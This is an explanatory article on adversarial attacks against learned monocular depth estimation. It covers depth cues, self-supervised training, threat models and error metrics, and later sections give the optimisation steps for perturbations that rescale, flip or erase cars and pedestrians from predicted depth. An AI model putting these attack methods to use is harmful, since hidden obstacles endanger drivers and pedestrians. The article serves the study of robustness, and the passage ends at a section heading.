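# Adversarial Attacks on Learned Depth Estimation and Visual Odometry

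## How distance is estimated from images and what an attack changes

Monocular depth estimation predicts the distance to the surface shown at each pixel of a single camera image. The output is a depth map, an array with one distance per pixel. Robots and cars can use depth maps to avoid obstacles, and one camera is cheaper and simpler than a laser scanner or a calibrated pair of cameras. An adversarial attack deliberately changes the scene, the lens or the image data to make the predicted distances wrong. Researchers have done this with faint changes to pixel values, printed patches, painted vehicles and projected light. Related attacks disrupt visual odometry, which tracks a camera's own motion from video.

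A single photograph does not contain enough information to determine how far away anything is. Each pixel records light from one direction, and that light could have come from a surface at any distance along it. Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus (2014), in *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network*, trained the first convolutional neural network to estimate depth from a single image. They point out that infinitely many scenes could have produced a given image. Even after the implausible scenes are excluded, they note, the overall scale remains ambiguous, so a picture of a furnished room could show a dollhouse. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What the Averages Hide*, give the simpler example of a photograph of a blank wall, which could be 1 m or 5 m away.

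A single image does not determine distance, so a network relies on regularities learned from its training images. Cars have similar heights, roads are mostly flat, parallel kerbs converge towards the horizon, gravel looks finer with distance, and near objects cover far ones. These regularities hold in most street scenes but are not guaranteed in any particular one. Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020) reasoned in *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* that a method for such an underdetermined problem would have inherent vulnerabilities. By that reasoning, an attacker only needs to compose an image in which a usually reliable regularity implies the wrong distance.

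### Two formulas for distance

Two of the regularities reduce to short formulas, which van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, set side by side. Let f be the camera's focal length in pixels and Z the distance to an object. If the object's true height is H and it spans h pixels in the image, similar triangles give h/f = H/Z, and so

Z = fH/h.

This requires the object's true size, which a network could supply by recognising the object as a car. The other formula does without it. Suppose a level camera sits at height Y above flat ground, and an object meets the ground y pixels below the horizon, at its ground contact point. The line of sight to that point drops by Y over a distance Z, so y/f = Y/Z and

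Z = fY/y.

For a camera with focal length f = 720 pixels mounted Y = 1.5 m above the road, fY = 1,080. A car whose tyres touch the road 54 pixels below the horizon is therefore 1,080/54 = 20 m away. If the contact point appears nine pixels higher, at 45 pixels below the horizon, the estimate rises to 24 m. The estimate is much more sensitive at long range. At 100 m, the contact point is only 10.8 pixels below the horizon, and a one-pixel shift changes the estimate by about 10 m. Errors in the assumed camera angle also affect the result. If the camera pitches by one degree, the horizon moves by about 13 pixels, and a calculation that ignores the pitch puts the 20 m car at roughly 16 m or 26 m, depending on the direction of the tilt.

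The two formulas can also give different distances for the same object. A car 1.5 m tall spans 54 pixels at 20 m. A half-size replica spans the same 54 pixels at 10 m, but it touches the road 108 pixels below the horizon. Someone who mistakes the replica for a real car would calculate 20 m from its size and 10 m from its contact point. Neither formula is written into a depth network, but its weights come to encode f and Y during training if the images all come from the same camera mounting. Only experiments can show which cue dominates. In the network that van Dijk and de Croon examined, it was the contact point.

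### How networks learn depth

In supervised training, each image comes with measured depth. Eigen and colleagues used measurements from a Kinect depth camera for indoor scenes and from LiDAR, a scanner that times reflected laser pulses, for street scenes. One part of their system processed the whole image to predict a rough layout, and another sharpened edges locally. Training adjusted the weights to reduce the difference between the logarithms of predicted and measured depth at each pixel, skipping pixels without a measurement.

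Measuring depth is expensive, and the measurements are sparse. In KITTI, a standard set of driving scenes, only about 5% of an image's pixels have a laser value, according to the survey by Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*. Self-supervised training avoids the need for these measurements by reconstructing one view from another. With a stereo pair, the network receives only the left image and predicts each pixel's disparity, the horizontal shift of the same point between the two views. The training program uses these disparities to synthesise the right image, and the network learns to reduce the difference between that image and the real one. Disparity is inversely proportional to depth, so a network that reconstructs the other view well has in effect learned depth, and the known spacing of the two cameras converts that depth to metres.

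Video can replace the second camera. A second network then estimates how the camera moved between two frames, and both networks train together. For a pixel p in one frame, the program computes where the same point should appear in the other:

p′ ~ K T D(p) K⁻¹ p.

K contains the camera's intrinsics, which are its focal length and image centre. From right to left in the formula, K⁻¹ turns the pixel p into a viewing direction, the predicted depth D(p) places a point along it, T applies the estimated camera motion, and K projects the point back to a pixel.

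Doubling every depth and the distance the camera travelled leaves p′ unchanged. The training error is therefore the same for a small, near scene filmed by a slow camera as for a large, far scene filmed by a fast one. This scale ambiguity explains a difference noted in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction* (Wong, Cicek and Soatto, 2020): training on video alone yields depth of unknown scale, while stereo training can yield depth in metres.

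This is why metric depth, which is in metres, is distinguished from relative depth, which is correct only up to an unknown factor and often an unknown offset. If D is a valid relative prediction, so is αD + β for any positive α. A relative model can place a van in front of a tree, but recovering metres from its output requires an external cue. *The Multipath Blind Spot* (2026) addresses this problem. Metric models must also account for an unknown focal length, f. In the example above, 54 pixels correspond to 20 m, but they would correspond to 40 m if f were 1,440. Some recent models take the intrinsics as an input, some estimate them from the image, and others first convert every image to a standard camera.

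Learned depth models can make large errors even without an attacker. Jiang and colleagues ran 11 recent metric architectures on 4,406 images of everyday scenes from seven datasets, and counted an image as failed when fewer than half of its pixels came within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. The best model, MoGe-3, failed on 7.7% of images when given the true camera intrinsics and on 23.8% without them. Across all models, 78.8% of failures had sound structure and were wrong only in scale. Driving scenes are easier, and MoGe-3 with intrinsics failed on only 0.3% of the KITTI images. Still, because a model can misjudge a whole scene without being attacked, any claim about an attack's effect should be reported with the model's error on clean images.

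Those 11 architectures are also a reasonable list of the models now in use. They include MoGe-2 and MoGe-3, UniDepthV2, UniK3D, Depth Pro, Metric3D-v2 and the metric branch of Depth Anything 3. Ten of the 11 build on DINOv2 or DINOv3, general-purpose image encoders that other researchers had already trained on large image collections. In *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025) chose nine models as the state of the art, four of them the same or nearly the same as models among the 11, along with relative-depth models such as Marigold and Depth Anything V2.

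Much of the attack literature concerns older depth networks. Wong and colleagues attacked Monodepth, Monodepth2 and PackNet on outdoor scenes. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, attacked Monodepth2, Depth Hints, ManyDepth and RobustDepth. Large errors in those networks do not prove that a current model would err as badly, but a current model's better average accuracy on ordinary images does not establish that it resists images chosen by an attacker.

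A moving machine usually needs to estimate its own motion as well as depth. Visual odometry estimates a camera's motion step by step, by finding the movement that best explains the change from one image to the next, so small errors add up along the route. Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) builds a map while estimating the camera's position in it.

Sensor fusion combines measurements from different sensors, such as cameras, radar and LiDAR, into one estimate. Radar and LiDAR measure range directly, so their measurements can conflict with a camera-based estimate that an attacker has distorted, though the combined estimate may still be close to the camera-based one.

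The experiments repeatedly use two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. KITTI contains street scenes recorded from a car with stereo cameras and a rotating LiDAR scanner. nuScenes contains 1,000 driving scenes with camera, LiDAR and radar data. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses nuScenes to measure how blurred camera images raise the depth error of sensor-fusion systems.

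### What an attacker knows, touches and aims for

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes poisoning, which corrupts a model during training, from evasion, which alters the input to a trained model without changing its weights. Pixel changes, patches and projected light are all evasion attacks.

A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights. The attacker can therefore compute a gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to push the predicted depth towards the attacker's goal, and follow it in many small steps. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most submit images and observe the outputs. This attacker can try many variations and keep the best, as *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth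 Estimation* (2025) does with an evolutionary search. The attacker can also optimise the attack on an available model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on a model it was not optimised for. NIST treats white-box attacks as a worst-case test and black-box attacks as the more practical threat. Gray-box attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

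An attacker's access to a system is separate from their knowledge of it. A digital attack edits pixel values after the camera has produced them, so the attacker needs access to the data stream. A physical attack changes the scene or the light without modifying the target system, but the pattern has to survive printing, weather and changes of viewpoint. Zheng and colleagues describe small digital perturbations as hard to carry over into the physical world for this reason. Many white-box attacks are physical, with the attacker optimising a patch on a known model and then printing it.

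An untargeted attack is meant to cause any large error, while a targeted attack is meant to produce a particular wrong output. One goal set by Wong and colleagues, for example, is to make every distance 10% greater. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (2024) includes the goals "Disappear", which gives a car the depth of the background behind it, and "Closer", which makes the car appear nearer to the camera. The direction of the error matters to a driver because an obstacle that seems too far away can cause a collision, and one that seems too near can cause needless braking.

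An attack can be designed for one image or for many. Wong and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each image, which took about 12 seconds, while the network processed a frame in 22 milliseconds. This makes their method too slow to alter live video. A universal perturbation applies one fixed pattern to many images. Similarly, a printed patch has to work across many images because it cannot change as the car approaches.

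### How researchers measure the error

Ordinary accuracy measures compare predicted depth with measured depth. The absolute relative error is the average of |p − g|/g over the pixels in an image, where p is the predicted depth and g is the measured depth. If a model predicts 24 m for a car that is 20 m away, the error at the car's pixels is 0.2. The root mean square error is in metres and gives large errors extra weight because it squares the differences before averaging them. δ₁ is the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the measured depth.

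Attack studies use similar names with other references. Wong and colleagues compute the absolute relative error against the attacker's target depth, so a low value means that the attack worked. Zheng and colleagues report a mean depth error,

E = Σ |d_attacked − d_clean| / n,

over the n pixels of the vehicle, where d_clean is the model's own prediction for the same vehicle with ordinary paint. Suppose the model places an ordinary car at 23 m when it really stands at 20 m, and places the attacked car at 20 m. The mean depth error is 3 m, although the attacked prediction is the right one. The absolute value also erases the direction of the error.

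Nugent and colleagues compute one score for how much a model's error against the true depth varies, and a separate score for how far its predictions drift from its earlier prediction. They omit the second score for relative-depth models because it is unclear how to set the scale and offset without using the true depth. Alignment can hide an attack completely. If an attack increases every predicted distance by 10%, the error computed after rescaling the prediction to fit the true depth does not change.

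Many authors also report the share of the object's pixels that the attack affected, but their thresholds for counting a pixel as affected vary widely. Zheng and colleagues, who give errors in metres, require a change of more than 10. *ODDR* (2023), which proposes a defence against patches, uses 0.1. *APARATE* (2023), an attack with patches, uses 0.1 for close objects and 0.01 for far ones. Values this small are consistent with a normalised scale, on which a step need not correspond to a fixed number of metres. For example, on a scale of inverse distance where 1 stands for 2 m, a drop of 0.01 moves an object from 5 m to about 5.1 m, but another from 50 m to about 67 m.

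Errors that different papers report in metres, as percentages or as normalised values therefore cannot be ranked against each other, even when all are called depth error. An error of 10 m is 50% for a car at 20 m and 12.5% for one at 80 m, and neither figure is enough to determine whether a vehicle would have braked. A few studies measure that separately. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025), on attacks against two-camera systems, reports the share of test runs in which the car fails to avoid the object.

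## The visual cues depth networks use, and errors when the cues conflict

A depth network can predict a badly wrong distance even without an optimised attack. A tilted camera, an unusual object or a painting on a pavement can cause the error by breaking a regularity the network relies on. Researchers find out which regularities matter by making two cues conflict in the same image and recording which one the predicted distance follows.

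Some of the resulting errors are unavoidable with a single image. A sharp photograph of a corridor that fills the camera's view produces nearly the same pixels as the corridor itself, so no single-image method can reliably tell them apart. Doing so requires another measurement, such as a second viewpoint or a laser range. If the edge of the print and the wall behind it are visible, the image contains evidence that the surface is flat. A network that still predicts a corridor has failed to use that evidence, and a better network could correct the error.

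### Position and size in an early network

MonoDepth, published in 2017, learned depth from the stereo pairs in KITTI. To find out which cue it used, van Dijk and de Croon cut cars out of KITTI images and pasted them into empty lanes in others. They moved each car away in small steps, up to three times its original distance. In one set of images, both the car's size and its ground contact point changed, as they would for a real car. In a second set only the contact point changed, and in a third only the size.

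When size and position changed together, the predicted distance stayed close to the correct distance. When only the contact point moved, MonoDepth still tracked the distance but slightly overestimated it, and its predictions were more scattered. When only the size changed, the predicted distance stayed the same, even for a car shrunk to a third of its size.

MonoDepth's last result is a legitimate reading of an ambiguous picture, since the shrunken car could be a small replica at the original distance. The experiment shows which cue the network prefers, and a network that prefers the ground contact point has to allow for camera pitch.

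A depth network could locate the horizon in each image or rely on a fixed camera pitch. Van Dijk and de Croon tested this in MonoDepth by comparing the horizon implied by its predicted road surface with the horizon derived from LiDAR. A regression coefficient of 1 would mean that the depth map fully reflected each shift in the horizon, and 0 would mean that it reflected a fixed pitch. In ordinary KITTI images, where the horizon shifts by about 10 pixels either way, the coefficient was 0.60. It was 0.71 when they cropped the images at different heights to imitate pitch angles of up to two or three degrees.

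Predicted distances to obstacles also changed with the crop. In the earlier example of a car at 20 m, a pitch of one degree would move the estimate to about 18 m or 22 m if the uncorrected 40% of the shift carried straight over to the distance, compared with 16 m or 26 m for a network that made no correction. With sideways tilt, the predicted road surface also tilted, but by less than the true angle. The images in these tests contained evidence of the camera's angle, and MonoDepth used only part of it.

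The contact point also has to be visible as an edge. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a refrigerator and a dog onto the road, MonoDepth predicted flat road in their place. It detected both once they had a dark shadow along the bottom, like the shadow under nearly every car in KITTI, although it detected the refrigerator only up to the gap between its doors. MonoDepth even detected a plain black triangle, at a distance that matched its lowest point, so an obstacle did not need a familiar shape or texture. When the middle of a car was erased but its bottom and side edges remained, MonoDepth still predicted an almost complete car. Without the bottom edge, it predicted two thin, separate objects.

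Colour mattered much less than contrast. MonoDepth's absolute relative error was 0.124 on unmodified images and 0.130 on greyscale ones, but it rose to 0.244 when a single flat colour replaced the texture of each class of object. An object that contrasts poorly with the road at its base could therefore disappear from the network's output even without an attack. These findings come from one early network trained on one dataset, and van Dijk and de Croon left open whether other networks behave the same way.

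### The pixels a depth network needs

Another way to study cues is to remove pixels and see how much the prediction suffers. Hu, Zhang and Okatani (2019), in *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, trained a second network to choose, for each image, a small set of pixels from which a fixed depth network could reproduce its own full-image prediction. The second network learned to minimise

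difference(N(I), N(I ⊗ M)) + λ · mean(M).

Here N is the depth network, I is the image, M is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and ⊗ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A larger λ makes the mask discard more of the image. On NYU-v2, a standard set of indoor scenes, one network had a root mean square error of 0.555 m when given every pixel. The error rose to 0.668 m with 59% of the pixels and to 0.758 m with 36%.

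The masks often kept a faint line where two surfaces met and dropped a stronger one nearby, and using an ordinary edge map as the mask gave less accurate depth than the learned masks did. On KITTI, the masks kept a guard rail but left out a white line painted on the road, and they almost always kept the region around the vanishing point. This may be partly because of how training weights errors, since distant points produce the largest errors in metres. The masks also kept the interiors of small objects. Hu and colleagues conjecture that the networks recognise such objects and use their size, which would differ from what MonoDepth did with cars, but a mask alone cannot establish this.

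Optimised perturbations work mostly through pixels that the network can largely do without. In *Analysis of Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation Through Adversarial Attacks*, Hu and Okatani (2019) used a one-step gradient attack to raise the same kind of network's error from 0.555 m to 1.055 m. They then kept only the important pixels of the attacked image, using a mask computed from the clean one. The error fell to 0.696 m, barely above the 0.683 m error with the same masking and no attack. Hu and Okatani later built a defence on this finding. It also suggests that a network could handle every cue sensibly and still be vulnerable to small pixel changes.

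### Current models in altered scenes

Newer models encode a wider range of cues, though unevenly. Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024) tested 20 large vision models in *DepthCues* for six cues that people use: height in the image, light and shadow, occlusion, perspective, size and texture gradient. They froze each model and trained a small network, called a probe, to solve a task for each cue from the model's internal features. The tasks included locating the horizon and deciding which of two regions on a textured plane was nearer. Depth Anything V2 ranked first overall, but no model did consistently well on all six cues, and recent models trained on single images were weak on texture gradient. A successful probe shows that a model's features contain the information, but not that the model uses it to predict depth.

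Nugent and colleagues tested the depth predictions directly. They used a procedural graphics generator to build 38 scenes, each around a chair, desk, cabinet, fish or cactus, then changed one aspect at a time, such as the camera, object shape, lighting or materials. This produced 13,693 variations with exactly known depth. They rescaled each prediction to fit the object's true depth before scoring it, so the ranking below reflects shape more than distance.

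| Model | Average error | Variation in error | Drift from own first prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Pro | 1.24 | 0.30 | 1.52 |
| UniDepthV2 | 1.40 | 0.27 | 1.40 |
| MoGe | 1.46 | 0.31 | 1.40 |
| Depth Anything V2 | 1.69 | 0.29 | – |
| Metric3D V2 | 1.70 | 0.29 | 1.72 |
| Depth Anything | 1.88 | 0.32 | – |
| Marigold | 2.17 | 0.40 | – |
| MiDaS | 2.25 | 0.40 | – |
| ZoeDepth | 2.42 | 0.41 | 2.86 |

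Lower is better in every column, and a dash marks a relative-depth model without a drift score. Depth Pro had the lowest error for every type of change, but UniDepthV2's error varied less. Lighting changes had little effect even with strong shadows, with an average variation of 0.18 across the models. The highest average, 0.55, came from changing the focal length while moving the camera so that the object stayed about the same size in the image. Rotating the camera around its viewing direction gave 0.42. In one rotated image, Depth Pro predicted that the middle of a fish was nearest to the camera, when the head was actually nearer.

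Changes to the objects also caused errors. When thin bars were placed in front of a chair, Depth Anything V2 predicted a nearly vertical seat. UniDepthV2 predicted a flat surface for a desk with a visible bump. Desks are usually flat, so the model seems to have relied on what it learned about desks instead of the image. Nugent and colleagues say people can easily perceive depth in these scenes, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain the errors. The tests did not include street scenes or several changes at once.

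### Size and height in vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. A researcher can ask it which of two objects is closer, although it does not produce a depth map. Zou and Marttinen (2026) asked eleven models from five families this question in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*.

They rendered 500 scenes for each condition, with two simple objects in a room, 2.5 to 7 m from the camera. The objects did not have to rest on the floor, so the closer one could appear higher in the image. In a size conflict, the closer object looked smaller and both appeared at the same height in the image. In a vertical conflict, the closer object appeared higher and both looked equally large. The floor, walls, shading and haze still indicated the correct depth order. For a more natural test, Zou and Marttinen selected similar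 conflicts from indoor photographs with depth-sensor measurements. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models; guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Rendered, cues agree | Rendered, size conflict | Rendered, vertical conflict | Photos, cues agree | Photos, size conflict | Photos, vertical conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.4 | 50.2 | 42.8 | 89.2 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
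| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.2 | 34.6 | 45.0 | 89.2 | 75.6 | 69.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 98.6 | 42.0 | 7.4 | 86.2 | 53.1 | 46.5 |
| InternVL3-38B | 98.4 | 39.0 | 24.2 | 87.5 | 70.8 | 63.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.6 | 32.6 | 46.8 | 86.9 | 64.1 | 52.8 |

Vertical conflict caused more errors than size conflict in eight of the eleven models. Vertical position is also the more reliable cue in ordinary pictures. In photographed pairs with a clear difference in vertical position, the lower object was closer 76.3% of the time, while in pairs with a clear difference in apparent size, the larger object was closer only 58.1% of the time. Larger models still made these errors, and so did a model fine-tuned for spatial reasoning, which scored 32.4% under vertical conflict.

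Zou and Marttinen then tested whether the models' internal features encoded the correct depth order. They averaged the features belonging to each object, subtracted one average from the other, and trained a linear probe to predict the depth order from the difference. In the training scenes, neither size nor height predicted depth. For Qwen3-VL-8B under vertical conflict, the probe found the correct order in 99.0% of rendered scenes, although the model answered correctly in only 42.8%. The probe's accuracy fell to 49% when they substituted an unrelated image, so its predictions depended on the image content.

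The model might still not have used that signal. To test this, Zou and Marttinen strengthened it by pushing the two objects' features apart along the direction the probe had found, towards whichever order the probe had predicted, without supplying the true order. Accuracy rose from 42.8% to 71.4% under vertical conflict and from 50.2% to 90.8% under size conflict, while pushing the features along random directions had almost no effect. Much of Qwen3-VL-8B's error on these scenes therefore seems to arise after it has encoded the depth order, when its later layers turn the objects' features into an answer.

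The evidence for this is weaker elsewhere. The same procedure raised Gemma-4-12B's accuracy under vertical conflict only from 34.0% to 37.6%, and lowered its accuracy on the photographs. Qwen3-VL-8B showed a much smaller gap on photographs with a vertical conflict, where the readout was correct in 82.6% of cases and the answer in 75.0%. The result also does not establish that a network built to output depth maps represents the correct distance internally when its output is wrong.

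### Pictures, screens, glass and mirrors

In a flat picture of a scene, the depicted depth conflicts with the depth of the surface the picture is on. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, recorded printed and drawn pictures, videos replayed on screens, and paintings on walls or floors. They filmed their real test set, which has 617 frames from 72 scenes, with a stereo camera and took the reference depth from a LiDAR-based depth camera fixed beside it.

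Single-image models did badly, with absolute relative errors of 0.28 for Depth Pro, 0.34 for Metric3D and 0.52 for the metric version of Depth Anything V2. Fitting each model's overall scale and offset to the true depth reduced these errors to 0.09, 0.17 and 0.17, so a large part of the problem was scale, which such models also misjudge in ordinary scenes. Four of the five existing stereo methods reached 0.03 or 0.04 without this fitting. Stereo matching measures how points shift between camera positions, and the points on a print shift like those on any flat sheet, whatever the print depicts.

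Models given several views of a scene do not always use them properly. VGGT and Dust3R, two large networks that reconstruct scenes from multiple images, had average disparity errors of 6.16 and 6.74 pixels, against 1.62 for the stereo method RAFT-Stereo. The additional views contained the evidence needed for a more accurate estimate, and Yao and colleagues attribute the larger errors to a strong bias towards single-image cues.

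Glass also causes errors in stereo matching. Yao and colleagues also used Booster, a dataset with many transparent and mirror-like objects. On transparent surfaces, RAFT-Stereo's disparity was wrong by more than two pixels at 67.8% of pixels, compared with 13.1% elsewhere. The figures for Depth Anything V2 were 78.0% and 47.3%. Both cameras can see objects behind a window, and a reflection in a mirror shifts between the two views much as a real room behind the wall would. Matching can then give a consistent distance to the background or the reflection instead of the surface. Yao and colleagues report no separate figure for mirrors, and their own real recordings contain no mirrors.

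Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) compared whole photographs with crops in *The 3D Mirage* to find out how much the surroundings help. They collected 468 photographs of street art, murals and large advertisements, marked the painted surfaces, and made four crops around the illusion in each. In one driving scene, Depth Anything V2 predicted a flat road from the full photograph but false obstacles from the crop. The full photograph evidently contained enough information for a correct prediction, but the crop alone may have been ambiguous.

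Nguyen and colleagues had no measured depth for these photographs, so they scored how uneven each predicted surface was. They rescaled the predicted depth within the marked area, computed how sharply its slope changed from pixel to pixel, and added up the largest values. All the models they tested predicted false relief. Scores ranged from 460 for the small version of the original Depth Anything to 2,083 for DepthFM, with 649 for Depth Pro and 995 for the large Depth Anything V2. In a control test, an image with an illusion scored about 861, and an edited version without it scored about 54. Because of the rescaling, a shallow ripple and a deep pit can get similar scores. The score also combines the full and cropped views, so it does not measure how much false relief remained when the surroundings were visible.

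A retrained model gives better evidence that single images often contain enough information. Nguyen and colleagues adapted Depth Anything V2 to predict smooth surfaces in the marked areas, then tested it on Yao and colleagues' pictures and screens without further training. With overall scale and offset fitted to the true depth, the adapted model's average disparity error was 1.75 pixels, compared with 5.81 for the original. That is close to the 1.62 of RAFT-Stereo, which uses two images. Ambiguity therefore cannot explain most of the original model's error on these scenes. However, the adapted model may have learned to flatten anything that looks painted. Nguyen and colleagues did not test it on potholes, kerbs or speed bumps, where flattening would hide a real hazard.

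## Imperceptible changes to the whole image

An attacker who can edit the image data can cause large errors in a depth network's estimates by changing nearly every pixel by a tiny amount. Unlike a misleading painting on a pavement, these changes can leave the photograph looking ordinary. Wong and colleagues showed 28 people 40 pairs of images and asked whether the two images in each pair were the same. Twenty pairs contained a perturbed copy, and on average people noticed only one of them.

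### From a gradient to a chosen depth map

Training adjusts a network's weights to suit the images. The attack uses the same kind of calculation but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. The attacker runs the network f on an image x, obtains the depth map f(x), and chooses a target depth map dᵗ, such as 1.1 × f(x) to place everything 10% farther away. The attacker then looks for a perturbation v, with one small number for each colour value in the image, that minimises

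ℓ(v) = ‖f(x + v) − dᵗ‖₁ / dᵗ.

This is the absolute difference between the predicted and target depths as a fraction of the target depth, taken over the whole depth map. The perturbation starts at zero. At each step, the program computes the gradient ∇ℓ, which gives the rate at which ℓ would rise if each colour value increased, and moves v a little in the opposite direction. It then clips the result:

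v ← clip(v − η∇ℓ(v), −ξ, ξ).

Here η is the step size and ξ is the largest change allowed. Clipping replaces any number above ξ with ξ and any number below −ξ with −ξ, so if ξ is 0.02, a change of 0.035 becomes 0.02. Wong and colleagues ran 500 steps for each image, with values of ξ from 0.002 to 0.02. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, 0.02 is about five of the 255 increments in an ordinary image file. A change of 0.002 is about half an increment, so saving the attacked image in such a file would round many of the changes away.

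Such small changes can shift an estimated distance by metres because there are so many of them. An image of 640 × 192 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 368,640 values. Suppose a network estimates that a car is 20 m away, and the mean absolute gradient of that estimate is 0.00027 m per unit of intensity. Changing one value by 0.02 then changes the estimate by about 0.005 mm. If every value changes by 0.02 in whichever direction increases the estimate, the total increase is 368,640 × 0.02 × 0.00027, or about 2 m, and the estimate becomes 22 m. If the directions were random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the estimate would typically change by about 3 mm. This linear illustration assumes that the gradients stay the same as the image changes. It also covers only one distance, whereas an attack on the whole depth map has to change 122,880 distances at once.

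Some of Monodepth2's responses to perturbations look roughly linear. Wong and colleagues added together two perturbations, one that brought the predicted scene 10% closer and one that moved it 10% farther away, and the predicted depth returned close to the original. When they applied a quarter, a half and then three quarters of a perturbation that mirrored a scene, the prediction shifted gradually toward the mirror image.

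The gradient still changes along the way, so many small steps usually work better than one large one. Hu and Okatani measured the difference on an indoor depth network, using an update that takes only the sign of each gradient:

x ← clip(x + α · sign(∇ℓ)).

The sign is positive because this attack is untargeted and increases the error. With a bound of 0.05, a single step raised the root mean square error from 0.555 m to 1.055 m, and ten steps raised it to 1.465 m. The share of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth fell from 84.3% to 24.9%. Researchers usually call this iterative method projected gradient descent (PGD).

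### Why a push away from the original prediction overshoots

Wong and colleagues minimise an objective that only pulls the output towards the target. Dense Adversarial Generation (DAG), an earlier attack on segmentation networks, also pushes the output away from the original prediction. This works for segmentation because the class probabilities for each pixel sum to one. Lowering the probability of "car" must raise the probability of at least one other class, which helps the pull towards the target class.

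A depth network outputs one number per pixel, and nothing comparable limits it. Suppose the original prediction is 20 m, the target is 22 m and the current prediction is p. If both terms use squared differences, the attacker minimises

(p − 22)² − (p − 20)² = 84 − 4p.

This expression keeps falling as p grows instead of reaching a minimum at 22 m, so the optimisation drives the prediction past the target. With absolute differences, the expression equals −2 for every p above 22 m, so nothing corrects a prediction that overshoots. Wong and colleagues adapted DAG to depth and compared it with their own objective under the same bounds. DAG consistently ended farther from the target, and its results generally varied more from image to image.

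### Scaling and flipping a scene

Scaling a scene preserves every shape and the order of the objects, so the attacked depth map looks as plausible as the clean one. With a perturbation bound of 0.02, Wong and colleagues moved Monodepth2's predictions for 200 KITTI images 5% or 10% closer or farther and came within about 0.5% of the target. With a bound of 0.002, they still came within about 1% of the 5% targets and 3% of the 10% targets. A 10% shift needed less than 30% more total change to the image than a 5% shift, and the changes appeared mainly along object boundaries and on the road.

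Larger shifts depended more on the perturbation bound. At a bound of 0.002 the attack could scale a scene by about 15%, and at 0.005 by about 20%. Beyond that, each further 5% of scaling added about 4% to the error, so the attacker gained little. At 0.02 the attack could scale a scene by 30%, moving a car from a predicted 20 m to about 26 m, with an error of only about 1%. Even at 45% the average error stayed below 2%, but the results became much less consistent.

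Mirroring the depth map was harder because the attack has to remove surfaces on one side of the image and create them on the other. A left-right flip took about twice as much total change as a 10% scaling and mostly succeeded with the largest bound. A top-bottom flip left an error of about 15%. The better results had ripples, and the worse ones still had parts of the cars and road at the bottom.

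The residual error suggests that Monodepth2 learned to predict near surfaces low in the image and far ones high up, almost regardless of what the pixels there show. Wong and colleagues tested this by turning unperturbed photographs upside down. Monodepth2 still predicted that the bottom of the image, now sky, was nearer than the top, now road. This fits van Dijk and de Croon's finding that the older MonoDepth used the point where a car touched the road to estimate its distance. The prediction depends partly on the positions of pixels, and the attacker can change only their values.

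The 15% figure alone would be weaker evidence, because a top-bottom flip of a street scene requires a much bigger change than scaling by 10%. Road a few metres away must appear many times farther away, and an unattacked prediction would miss the flipped target by far more than 15%. Two other results help to separate the size of the change from the bias. In one, the attack replaced a street scene with the depth map of a different KITTI image, adding walls or vegetation and removing vehicles. This took about as much total change as a left-right flip, and the new scenes kept the usual layout with near surfaces at the bottom.

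The other comes from indoor images, where the order of difficulty reversed. For VNL, a network trained on measured indoor depth, flipping the scene from top to bottom was easier than flipping it from left to right. Wong and colleagues explain that indoor layouts are more varied, so the network is less likely to associate height in the image with distance. They add that the two sides of a room often differ more than the two sides of a street, which makes a left-right flip a larger change indoors. They tested only 20 indoor images because each took so long to compute.

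### Removing an object, even from outside it

An attacker can also target one object and leave the rest of the depth map alone. Let M be a mask that equals 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. To remove a pedestrian, Wong and colleagues used the target

dᵗ = (1 − M) ∘ f(x) + M ∘ d_fill,

where ∘ multiplies pixel by pixel and d_fill interpolates across the gap from the depths along the pedestrian's outline. In their examples the attack made a car, pedestrians and cyclists disappear from the predicted depth, leaving an apparently open road. With a different target, it shifted an object sideways by about 8% of the image or lifted a car by about 42%, so that the depth map contained a car in the air.

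Some objects were harder to alter than others. When the goal was to change the predicted distance of all vehicles or all vegetation by 10% and leave everything else in place, the remaining error was about 1%, compared with about 6% for people and traffic signs. Changing part of a scene was also harder than scaling all of it. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the network's use of context, since altering the prediction for one object tends to affect its surroundings too.

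The perturbations that removed an object from the depth map extended beyond its outline, so Wong and colleagues tested whether those outer changes mattered. They first allowed changes only within the object, which removed some objects completely but erased only the outer part of others. They then allowed changes only outside the object, and parts of it still disappeared.

A depth network computes each distance from a wide area of the image, so changes outside an object can in principle alter its estimated distance, and the experiment shows that an attacker can exploit this. The evidence consists of example images, and none of the attacks from outside an object removed the whole object. Wong and colleagues raise the possibility that a billboard could make a nearby car vanish, but their experiment does not establish this. It changed the surroundings freely and digitally, while a billboard would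 occupy a small area and its pattern would have to work after printing and from different viewing positions.

### Larger shifts, fixed perturbations and transfer

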